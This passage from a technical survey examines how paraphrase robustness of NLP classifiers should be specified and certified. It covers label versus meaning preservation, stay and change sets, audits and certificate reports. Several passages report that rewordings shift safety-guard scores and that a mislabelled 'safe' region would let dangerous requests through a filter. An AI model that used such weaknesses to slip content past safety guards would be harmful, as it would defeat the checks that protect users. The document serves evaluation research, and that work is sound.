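This filter is fairly weak. On 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were rated at least 4 out of 5. Keeping only its most confident verdicts raised this to 92%, but the filter then accepted just 6.5% of the similar pairs. It probably does better on real paraphrases, since only about a quarter of the test pairs were that similar. Still, it accepted a paraphrase that changed "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" to "They should go back to their own country",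 which lowered a guard's safety score from 0.50 to 0.02. The second sentence is a familiar taunt against immigrants, so the lower score is defensible.

A same-meaning filter can also be too strict for this task. "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" implies that the user asked for something unsafe, while "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" does not. Both are harmless refusals and should get the same verdict, but one guard scored them 0.41 and 0.98. Pinneri and Louizos also wrote a set of refusals by hand, including one in pirate slang and "Let's move on to another topic, shall we?". These sentences share a purpose but not a meaning, so they are examples of label preservation.

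Depending on the guard, between 24% and 83% of the answers given a middling score had at least one paraphrase that changed the verdict. For answers that the guards confidently rated safe, the share was below 1%. Without labels for the paraphrases, it is unclear how many of these changes were mistakes.

### Questions with the same answer

The correct answer seems like a natural label for a question, at least when the system replies with a single word. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city has the Eiffel Tower?" are different questions, but the reply to both should be "Paris". Grouping them is no worse than grouping positive reviews of different films. However, only someone who knows both answers can tell that the questions belong together, and a fuller reply, such as "The capital of France is Paris", fits only the first.

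Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, make the answer one condition among several. They test models that answer questions from a supplied document. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, should accept a rewording only if:

- each question entails the other;
- the new question adds nothing irrelevant and omits nothing important;
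- it has the same meaning, and equivalent terminology, within the subject's field;
- it has the same correct answer.

For example, a request for percentage shares is not equivalent to a request for ratios. The last condition adds little, since two questions that meet the others almost always have the same answer.

Even with these written rules, people found equivalence hard to judge. Two annotators checked 150 examples, and their agreement on equivalence had a kappa of 0.63, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their kappa was 0.79 on whether an answer was faithful to the document. One printed rewording turned "Who are the competitors of Hercules Capital?" into "Which companies compete with Hercules Capital and belong to the same industry?". The document lists competitors ranging from private equity funds to chartered banks, so the added condition could exclude some of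 them.

Comparing sentence vectors could not replace the judge. With one search method, Sharma and colleagues considered only rewordings whose vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 to the original's. The judge still rejected 60% of the rewordings that misled one small model and 67% of those that misled another.

Faghih and colleagues, by contrast, test whether two questions request the same information. GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased questions from two factual and two mathematical collections, then checked whether each paraphrase kept the original's intent, assumptions and constraints. A second program checked that the original and the paraphrase followed from each other. Five annotators then judged whether the questions in about 1,250 pairs "ask the exact same thing", meaning that either could replace the other without changing the answer. They agreed with these two checks on 92.4%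 to 98.0% of the pairs, depending on the collection.

These figures are high for single pairs, but errors add up over a whole set. Agreement was lowest, at 92.4%, on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with about 8.4 paraphrases each. If each disagreement is a bad paraphrase that the filters accepted, and such errors are independent, about half of the problems have at least one bad paraphrase. When Faghih and colleagues also required a second, newer model to approve each paraphrase, agreement rose to about 97.7%. By the same calculation, 10% to 16% of the sets would still contain a bad paraphrase, depending on the second model.

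The stricter filter also made the best models look more stable. With the first filter, GPT-4.1's result on the original problem differed from its most common result on the paraphrases for 3.1% of problems. When GPT-5 also had to approve the paraphrases, this fell to 2.0%. For Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model, the rate barely changed, from 13.7% to 13.1%. Bad paraphrases seem to affect this measure most when a model makes few mistakes of its own.

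For the factual questions, Faghih and colleagues grade each free answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so each output again gets one of a few labels. But these labels can't show which questions are equivalent, because the right label for every question is "correct".

### Instructions that apply to many inputs

An instruction has no correct answer until it is applied to something. A model judge, for example, is a language model that grades the output of other models. If its prompt is "Is the response understandable?", the correct answer is yes for some responses and no for others. Two such prompts, p and p′, set the same task if O_p(r) = O_p′(r) for every response r, where O_p(r) is the correct verdict on r under prompt p. This criterion still compares labels, but it compares them across every possible response, much as Carnap's test for synonymy covers everything a speaker might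 apply a word to.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had Claude 3 Opus write four new versions of each grading prompt. Three annotators then rated whether pairs of prompts require the same evaluation task. Their average rating was 76 out of 100, with a kappa of 0.78. The high kappa suggests that they agreed about which pairs fell short, so the average was probably below 100 because some of the prompts really did differ.

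One of the reworded prompts replaces "understandable" with "clear and easy to comprehend". Subasic and colleagues argue that the two have the same content, but that mentioning ease hints at a higher standard. The content may differ too, since a tax form can be understandable without being easy, in which case the two prompts set different tasks.

Ten people also graded 650 items using the reworded prompts, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.80. Language models reached 0.89 when the prompt stayed the same, but with reworded prompts their kappa fell to 0.24 according to the paper's text, or 0.40 according to the average in its results table. Differences between the prompts could justify some of this drop, but probably not most of it, since people given the same reworded prompts were much more consistent.

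For a robot, the action it takes replaces the label. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, study models that turn a camera image and an instruction into the movements of a simulated arm. Claude Opus 5 wrote paraphrases of the instructions, and Claude Sonnet 5 was prompted to accept only those that would require a competent robot to do exactly the same thing "in every situation". A paraphrase could not add a constraint, such as which hand to use, or clear up anything that the original left vague. Of the 118 paraphrases that failed, Sonnet rejected 115, and the other three fell below a minimum similarity between sentence vectors. Sonnet rejected one paraphrase for replacing careful placement with "drop", although its similarity to the original was 0.93.

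Despite these rules, one of the researchers later found that 78 of 240 paraphrases that had passed (32%) changed the task. The researcher judged whether a robot that followed the original exactly would also have followed the paraphrase exactly. The figure is uncertain because only one person made the judgements and recorded no reasons for them. Still, disagreements could easily arise over whether a paraphrase preserves the task. For example, one original instruction is to pick up a black bowl and place it on a plate, and one paraphrase says that the plate is where the bowl "needs to go". A robot that pushed the bowl onto the plate would satisfy the paraphrase but not the original. The two are equivalent if only the bowl's final position matters, but not if the movement matters too.

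The disputed paraphrases don't explain why the robots did badly with reworded instructions. On one group of tasks, paraphrasing the instructions lowered the success rate of a model called OpenVLA by 38.0 percentage points. When Li and colleagues counted only the paraphrases the researcher had accepted, the drop was still 35.7 points.

Some instructions for computers have an exact criterion for equivalence. The catalogue in *perturber* includes rewrites of schemas, which are formal descriptions of the data a program accepts. Two schemas are equivalent if they accept the same data, and one can prove this for a simple rewrite, such as listing the rules in a different order. Other rewordings in the catalogue keep the meaning, and some reworked reasoning problems keep only the answer, but *perturber* calls them all "semantics-preserving".

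For each criterion, the table gives a pair of texts that the criterion should accept even though they differ in meaning.

| What must stay the same | Acceptable pair with different meanings | Type of criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Choice from a list (Lan and colleagues, label check) | Two slightly different sensor readings | Label |
| Safety verdict (Pinneri and Louizos) | "I cannot answer that" and "Let's move on to another topic" | Label, though the filter tests meaning |
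| Correct answer, used alone | "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city has the Eiffel Tower?" | Label |
| Information requested (Faghih and colleagues), or the full list of conditions (Sharma and colleagues) | None | Meaning |
| Evaluation task (Subasic and colleagues) | The same grading prompt with and without "You are an expert evaluator" | Label for every input |
| Robot behaviour (Li and colleagues) | "Put the bowl on the plate" and "I want the bowl on the plate" | Label for every situation |

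The last two criteria concern verdicts and actions, but they are almost as strict as requiring the same meaning. In a scene with only one bowl, "Pick up the black bowl" and "Pick up the bowl" lead to the same action. The pair still fails the requirement "in every situation", because another scene might also contain a white bowl.

### What happens as tasks accumulate

General systems also come closer to requiring sameness of meaning because they perform many tasks. A safe rewording has to preserve the label on every task, so adding a task can shrink the set of safe rewordings but never enlarge it.

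Suppose an online shop uses a program to handle customers' messages. It sends each message to a department, identifies the action the customer wants, and rates how formal the message is so that the reply can match. The table gives the correct labels for an invented message and three rewordings.

| Message | Department | Action | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please cancel my order for the blue lamp." (original) | orders | cancel | formal |
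| "Hey, can you scrap my blue lamp order?" | orders | cancel | informal |
| "Please cancel my order for the green lamp." | orders | cancel | formal |
| "Please deliver my order for the blue lamp on Friday." | orders | deliver | formal |

If the program only has to choose a department, all four messages are equivalent. Adding the second task removes the request for delivery from this set. Adding the third removes the message that begins with "Hey", the only one of the other three that means the same as the original. The message about the green lamp remains. So after three tasks, the program may treat orders for different lamps alike but not two ways of cancelling the same order. A fourth task, identifying the product, would remove the message about the green lamp and leave only the original.

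The overlap shrinks towards the original's synonyms only if all the tasks depend on meaning alone. Tasks about style exclude synonyms with a different tone, and tasks about wording exclude still more. People ask chatbots to count the letters in a sentence, correct its spelling or find a rhyme for its last word. One possible task is to say whether a message matches "Please cancel my order for the blue lamp." letter for letter, and only the original does. If the tasks include everything that anyone could ask about a text, the overlap therefore shrinks to the text itself. Goodman's argument about exact synonyms leads to the same conclusion.

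Each yes-or-no task divides texts into two groups, so k tasks can in principle tell apart up to 2^k texts. That means 103 perfectly chosen tasks would be enough to tell apart all 10^31 variants of a typical film review. Real tasks would separate far fewer variants, because many of them draw on the same features of a text, but a general chatbot receives far more than 103 kinds of request.

Each prompt normally sets only one task, so someone who chooses the permitted rewordings separately for each prompt can ignore other tasks. But they first have to understand the prompt well enough to know what its task is. A shared list of swaps, like the ones used for classifiers, avoids this work, but each swap has to be safe for every task that might come up, and hardly any would be. Replacing "film" with "movie" is harmless in "Summarise this film review", but it changes the correct answer to "How many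 letters are in the word 'film'?" and turns "What is the difference between a film and a movie?" into nonsense.

Lan and colleagues separate the instruction from the material, which avoids much of this problem. If a developer fixes the instruction "Is this review positive?", the review can change in any way that keeps its sentiment, even though the same chatbot would count the review's letters if asked. The instruction needs its own criterion for acceptable changes only if users can reword it. The studies of questions, model judges and robots all use sameness of meaning, or something close to it, as that criterion.

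Label preservation and meaning preservation differ most for a narrow classifier. A guard model can treat any two harmless refusals alike, but a model with more tasks can ignore fewer differences between texts. If an assistant accepts any request, a rewording that never changes the correct response has to preserve the meaning and usually the style, so label preservation can be the stricter target.

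## How can a guarantee be stated and checked against both kinds of error?

A classifier that always gives the same answer passes every stability test, so a guarantee against both kinds of error also has to list changes that must alter the output.

### A specification in two parts

For a text x with the correct label y, such a specification consists of two sets:

- a stay set, in which every text must get the label y;
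- a change set, in which every text x′ comes with a new label, different from y, that the classifier must give it.

The toy classifier from the first section adds up a number for each word and outputs "positive" if the total is above zero. The stay set of "One of the best films ever made" contains twelve texts, and their lowest total was 0.2. For the change set, suppose a rewriter replaces "best" with "worst", which counts −0.9, or "poorest", which counts −0.6, and may still replace "films" and "made" as before. All eight resulting texts should be labeled negative. Their highest possible total is −0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 = −0.4, so the classifier labels them all correctly. The proof works the same way for both sets, except that here the change set needs the highest total instead of the lowest.

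Chen and colleagues also define the two errors over separate sets, but they count an error in the change set only if the classifier keeps its old answer. This works with two labels but can miss errors with three. In MNLI, for example, an antonym might turn an entailment into a contradiction while the classifier switches to "neither". That answer is wrong but isn't counted as an error, so the specification should state the new label.

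If the stated labels are right, a classifier that satisfies both parts makes no error-region mistake on any text in either set. The specification does not constrain the classifier on other texts.

### When the two sets overlap

No classifier can satisfy a specification that puts the same text in both sets. Suppose that for "The acting in this film is stunning", the stay set contains the versions that replace "stunning" with "amazing" or "shocking", and the change set contains the versions that replace it with "awful" or "shocking". The classifier would then have to label the "shocking" version both positive and negative.

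A program can find such conflicts without running the classifier or asking anyone for labels. If each set allows a fixed list of words at each position, the sets overlap exactly when their lists share a word at every position. The program only has to compare the two lists at each position, even if each set contains 10^31 texts.

Conflicts are easier to miss when the sets come from different kinds of rule. For example, the stay set might allow one mistyped character and the change set might contain negations. "The ending is not funny" then belongs to both sets for "The ending is now funny". A similar conflict occurs in a dataset that Casadio and colleagues use for recognising when users ask whether they are talking to a machine. The dataset labels "are robot you you a" as negative because it is ungrammatical, but scrambling the words of a genuine question can produce nearly the same string.

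Someone has to resolve each conflict, preferably by asking annotators. They would probably call "shocking acting" negative, so "shocking" should come off the stay list. If they can't agree, the text can be left out of both sets, but the guarantee then won't cover it.

Proofs that use ranges of numbers can fail even when the stay set and the change set share no text. Suppose each word is represented by a single number, the stay set allows words at 0.1 and 0.6, and the change set contains a word at 0.4. The range from 0.1 to 0.6 includes 0.4, so a verifier can't prove both that the label stays the same across the range and that it changes at 0.4, though a classifier could label all three words correctly. Splitting the stay set into two smaller ranges that exclude 0.4 would solve the problem.

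### Sources of cases for both sets

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language classifiers. Besides simple examples with known labels, it has two kinds of test that correspond to the two sets. An invariance test makes a label-preserving change and checks that the output stays the same. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a stated direction or to a stated label, and checks that it does.

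Both follow metamorphic testing, a software engineering technique in which testers check the relation between two outputs instead of checking either output alone. They can therefore use unlabelled texts. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) draws on the same approach to test in-context learning, where a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt.

Pairs of Quora questions can test for both kinds of error. If a tester changes a person's name in both questions, the answer to whether they are duplicates should stay the same. If the name changes in only one, they should no longer be duplicates. The same applies to places, as when "Turkey" replaces "England" in one of two questions about England's population. BERT failed 11.8% of the tests that changed the name in both questions and 35.1% of those that changed it in one. RoBERTa failed 9.4% and 30.1%. Both networks were about 91%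 accurate on the ordinary data. A list of interchangeable names could not express this specification, because whether the answer should change depends on whether the swap is made in one question or both.

However, many directional tests don't detect excessive invariance. In one, Ribeiro and colleagues added negative sentences such as "You are lame." to tweets about airlines and counted a failure if the sentiment score rose by more than 0.1. Google's commercial sentiment service failed 34.6% of the cases and Microsoft's failed 0.8%. But a classifier that ignored the added sentence would pass every case, since its score would not rise.

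Welbl and colleagues used interval bounds to prove that a model does not become more confident when words are deleted from its input. This property, which Casadio and colleagues describe, has the same limit, because a model with constant confidence would satisfy it. A change set should therefore include only tests that require a new label.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) offers another source of cases. It defines a contrast set as any sample of texts within some distance of an original, each paired with its own correct label. A model is consistent on a contrast set only if it labels every text in it correctly.

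Certified accuracy and contrast consistency are both all-or-nothing, but certified accuracy scores each variant by the original's label, while contrast consistency uses the variant's own. A contrast set can therefore properly include texts whose correct label differs from the original's. A poor choice of distance also does less damage, because it affects which texts the experts write but not how they label them. However, the experts have to write and label each text, so a contrast set can test a classifier on a few neighbours but can't prove anything about the rest.

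### Staying correct instead of staying the same

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, define robustness in terms of linguistic rules. A rule such as negation turns a text into a set of new texts, each with its own correct label. For "the movie was good", negation produces "the movie was not good", "a bad film" and "it is false that the movie is good". An idealised oracle rejects any result that doesn't belong to the task, such as a risotto recipe when the task is to judge film reviews.

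Let p be the classifier's performance on the task, p′ its performance on the texts that the rule produces, and τ a small tolerance. The classifier is semantically robust to the rule if the average of p′ is at least p − τ. If its accuracy on ordinary reviews is 90% and the tolerance is 5 points, it must label at least 85% of the negated reviews correctly, which usually means giving a negated review a different label from the original.

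BERT reached 90% accuracy on a standard set of film-review sentences and 79% on negated sentences built from templates, so it meets the definition only with a tolerance of about 11 points. Four kinds of much smaller network were also about 90% accurate on the ordinary sentences, but scored between 40% and 48% on the negated ones, where guessing would give about 50%. Presumably they relied mostly on words like "good" and did not account for the negation. Adding negated examples to the training data raised accuracy on negated sentences to 64% and 60% for the two better kinds but hardly helped the others.

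Interval-bound training didn't solve the problem either. It left fully connected networks at about 40% on negation and raised convolutional ones from 38% to between 47% and 50%. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska conclude that robustness in the usual sense doesn't carry over to linguistic rules. That seems plausible, but they trained for stability only within a distance of 0.01 or less in a vector space about 3.17 across, so their result is weak evidence about networks trained against full word lists.

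The definition is also weaker than a certificate in one respect, because it concerns an average. A classifier that passes at 85% may always fail on the same few sentences, which an attacker could look for. Requiring correctness on every text instead is feasible with templates, because each template has a fixed label and a finite number of ways to fill it in.

The fixed label may be wrong, though. One template labels sentences like "This horror movie is not extremely boring" as positive, when many readers would take that as faint praise at best. For "The food is not poor", CheckList accepts either "positive" or "neutral". Allowing several labels makes the requirement weaker but less likely to be mistaken.

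### Training against both errors

Chen and colleagues designed Balanced Adversarial Training in response to their finding that training on synonyms alone made networks ignore more antonyms. For each training text x, a program makes a synonym version x_s and an antonym version x_a. The loss in the better of their two variants is

L = L_task + λ · max(0, d(x, x_s) + m − d(x, x_a)).

L_task is the ordinary loss for predicting the label of x, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The distance d, from 0 to 1, measures how far apart the network's internal vectors for two texts are. The margin m, which Chen and colleagues set to 1, is how much farther from x the antonym version should be than the synonym version. If the synonym version is 0.2 from x and the antonym version is 0.5 from x, the penalty is λ × (0.2 + 1 − 0.5) = 0.7λ. The penalty is zero only if the synonym version has the same vector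 as x and the antonym version is at the maximum distance of 1.

After balanced training, the antonym attack succeeded against BERT on MNLI 34.3% of the time, compared with 57.5% after ordinary training and 63.3% after SAFER training. The synonym attack succeeded 25.7% of the time, compared with 36.6% after ordinary training and 10.6% after SAFER. Balanced training thus reduces both errors relative to ordinary training, and accuracy on unaltered text stayed at about 84%, but it gives less than half the protection against synonyms that SAFER does. On the Quora questions, the antonym attack's success rate against BERT fell from 44.9% to 16.2%, and the synonym attack's fell from 21.2% to 15.7%.

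The antonyms used in training and in the attack both came from WordNet, and Chen and colleagues don't report whether balanced training helps with negation. The loss also moves the antonym version away from the original without giving it a new label, even when the antonym leaves the correct label unchanged. Some of the improvement may therefore be new excessive sensitivity, which nobody measured.

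### Building regions from sentences

Casadio and colleagues work on the stay set. Their pipeline, published in a journal in 2025, builds each region from variants of a whole sentence. They apply it to the questions about talking to a machine and to a second task, recognising medical questions.

1. Programs make variants of each question by adding typos, changing words and having the language model Vicuna rephrase it.
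2. A sentence encoder, a network that converts a whole sentence to a list of numbers, turns the question and its variants into vectors, which a program encloses in a rotated box.
3. A small classifier trains on difficult points inside the boxes.
4. A verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives the right label at every point in each box.

Even the first step, choosing which changes to permit, depends on the task. Negation is permitted when the task is to identify questions about whether the user is talking to a chatbot, because "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" still asks about that. Casadio and colleagues excluded negation for medical questions because it could turn "pain when straightening knee" into "no pain when straightening knee", whose label is unclear.

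Verifiability, the share of boxes that the verifier can prove, is easy to raise by making the boxes tiny. With cubes that extended 0.005 in each direction around a sentence's vector, the verifier succeeded for 88.7% of the identity questions and 97.9% of the medical ones. But few newly generated variants fell inside any of the cubes. This share, which Casadio and colleagues call generalisability, was 1.95% for the identity questions and 0.09% for the medical ones, so the certificates covered little beyond the original sentences.

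For boxes built from variants, the best classifier had a verifiability of 21.9% on identity questions and 73.5% on medical ones. The proven boxes contained 21.7% and 70.6% of the variants, respectively. The boxes appear to have been built from these same variants, since the totals match exactly, so the figures are not evidence about unseen rewordings.

Because of the embedding gap, a box may also contain sentences with the wrong label. To measure this, Casadio and colleagues introduced the embedding error, the share of regions that contain at least one sentence from another class. They checked 40,270 variants of questions that were not about identity. In the worst case, 3 of the 3,400 boxes contained such a variant, an embedding error of 0.09%. The embedding error was zero for the 989 medical boxes.

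The 0.09% may be too low for the proven boxes, which are the ones that matter. The number of stray sentences differs between classifiers even when the boxes are the same, so the count apparently includes only sentences in proven boxes. The verifier proved about 744 of the 3,400 boxes, which would make the rate among proven boxes about 0.4%.

More importantly, the embedding error doesn't include mistakes from the first step of the pipeline. Two annotators checked 50 of Vicuna's rephrasings of identity questions. One judged that 20% no longer had the right label, and the other judged that 24% didn't. One rephrasing changed "does that make you a computer or an actual human?" to "does that make it a machine or a person". Both annotators rated the meaning as very similar but the label as different. The pipeline treats such a sentence as a correct member of the box, so the embedding error doesn't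 count it as a stray.

The annotators often disagreed about which labels had changed, and the best classifier used only rephrasings that passed a similarity filter. The filter removed about a third of the identity rephrasings, but nobody relabelled the rest. The low embedding error is therefore good evidence that the boxes rarely contain unrelated questions, but weak evidence that everything in them has the right label.

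The harm from a sentence that doesn't belong in a region depends on the region's label. A chatbot that mistakes a harmless question for one about its identity may annoy the user by disclosing that it is a machine. But if a region labelled "safe" contains a dangerous request, the proof guarantees that the filter will let that request through.

### What 300 labels can establish

An audit checks some members of a stay set instead of assuming that they all keep the original label. Suppose a film review has 65 changeable words with two substitutes each, which gives 3^65 variants, or about 10^31. If 300 random variants are checked and none has a new label, the 95% upper bound on the share of variants with a new label is about 1% (0.99^300 is about 0.05). In a set of this size, that bound still allows about 10^29 label flips.

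Labeling a larger sample does little to support a guarantee about every variant, because annotators would have to label 95% of the set to rule out even a single label flip with 95% confidence. But one confirmed flip is enough to show that the set doesn't preserve the label.

A random audit is good at finding single bad swaps. If "shocking" always flips the label, 300 draws will almost certainly include a case, because the word occurs in a third of the variants. But if the label flips only when five particular words all have particular substitutes, only one variant in 243 is affected, and the audit misses it 29% of the time. With ten such words, the audit misses it more than 99% of the time.

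Random variants are also unlike text people would normally write, because they change about 43 of the 65 words. Only 8,451 of the 10^31 variants change two words or fewer, and a random sample will practically never include one. Annotators could label all 8,451, but at a minute each this would take about 140 hours for one review. A guarantee limited to two swaps covers far fewer texts but is much easier to check. For larger sets, part of the budget should go to people who search for label flips, since Tramèr and colleagues' human editor found far more than a program did.

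The same number of labels is more useful for a claim about random rewordings, such as the lower bound on accuracy from *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness*, than for a claim about the worst ones. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of the originals correctly, and rewording changes the correct label in 5% of cases and the classifier's output in 10%. The bound is then 0.90 − 0.05 − 0.10, or 75%. To estimate the rate of label change, annotators would label one random variant of each of 300 reviews. If none of the correct labels had changed, the rate would be below about 1% with 95% confidence, and the bound would rise to 79%.

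The calculation counts every change of output as a possible mistake. Suppose two sentiment classifiers both have the rates in the example, and both were right about every original review whose label or output changed. The first changes its output only on reviews whose correct label stayed the same, and it gets 75% of the rewordings right. The second makes half of its output changes on exactly the 5% of reviews whose label changed, and it gets 85% right. To tell the two apart, testers have to measure output changes separately for rewordings that keep the label and rewordings that flip it.

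### What a certificate report should state

Casadio and colleagues recommend that, in addition to verifiability, researchers report how they built their regions and the regions' size, generalisability and embedding error. Readers also need to know whose labels the guarantee refers to and whether the classifier responds to changes that matter. The table shows what a report might contain for an invented film-review classifier.

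| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | "Is the reviewer's overall opinion of the film positive or negative?", with the full annotation guide |
| Annotators | Five fluent English readers per text; a label needs four votes |
| Perturbation set | Up to two swaps from a published word list |
| Certified accuracy | 74% of 1,000 test reviews, scored by the original label |
| Random audit | One variant from each of 300 reviews: no new labels |
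| Directed search | Two people looked for label flips in 50 reviews and found one or more in 6 |
| Ignored changes | 500 edited reviews with a new correct label: classifier gave the new label for 68% of negations and 81% of antonyms |

The two audit results are consistent, because a review with thousands of variants may have only one that flips the label. The directed search found label flips in 12% of the reviews it covered, and a classifier certified on such a review must be wrong about at least one variant. If certified reviews are as likely as others to have label flips, the classifier is right about every permitted variant for about 65% of reviews instead of 74%. The true figure may be lower, since the searchers could have missed some flips.

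The edits in the last row are outside the perturbation set, so the certificate doesn't cover them. They should come from people or word lists that had no part in the training. The report should also give a separate result for each type of edit, because one type can't substitute for another. SAFER training, for example, had different effects on antonyms and negations.
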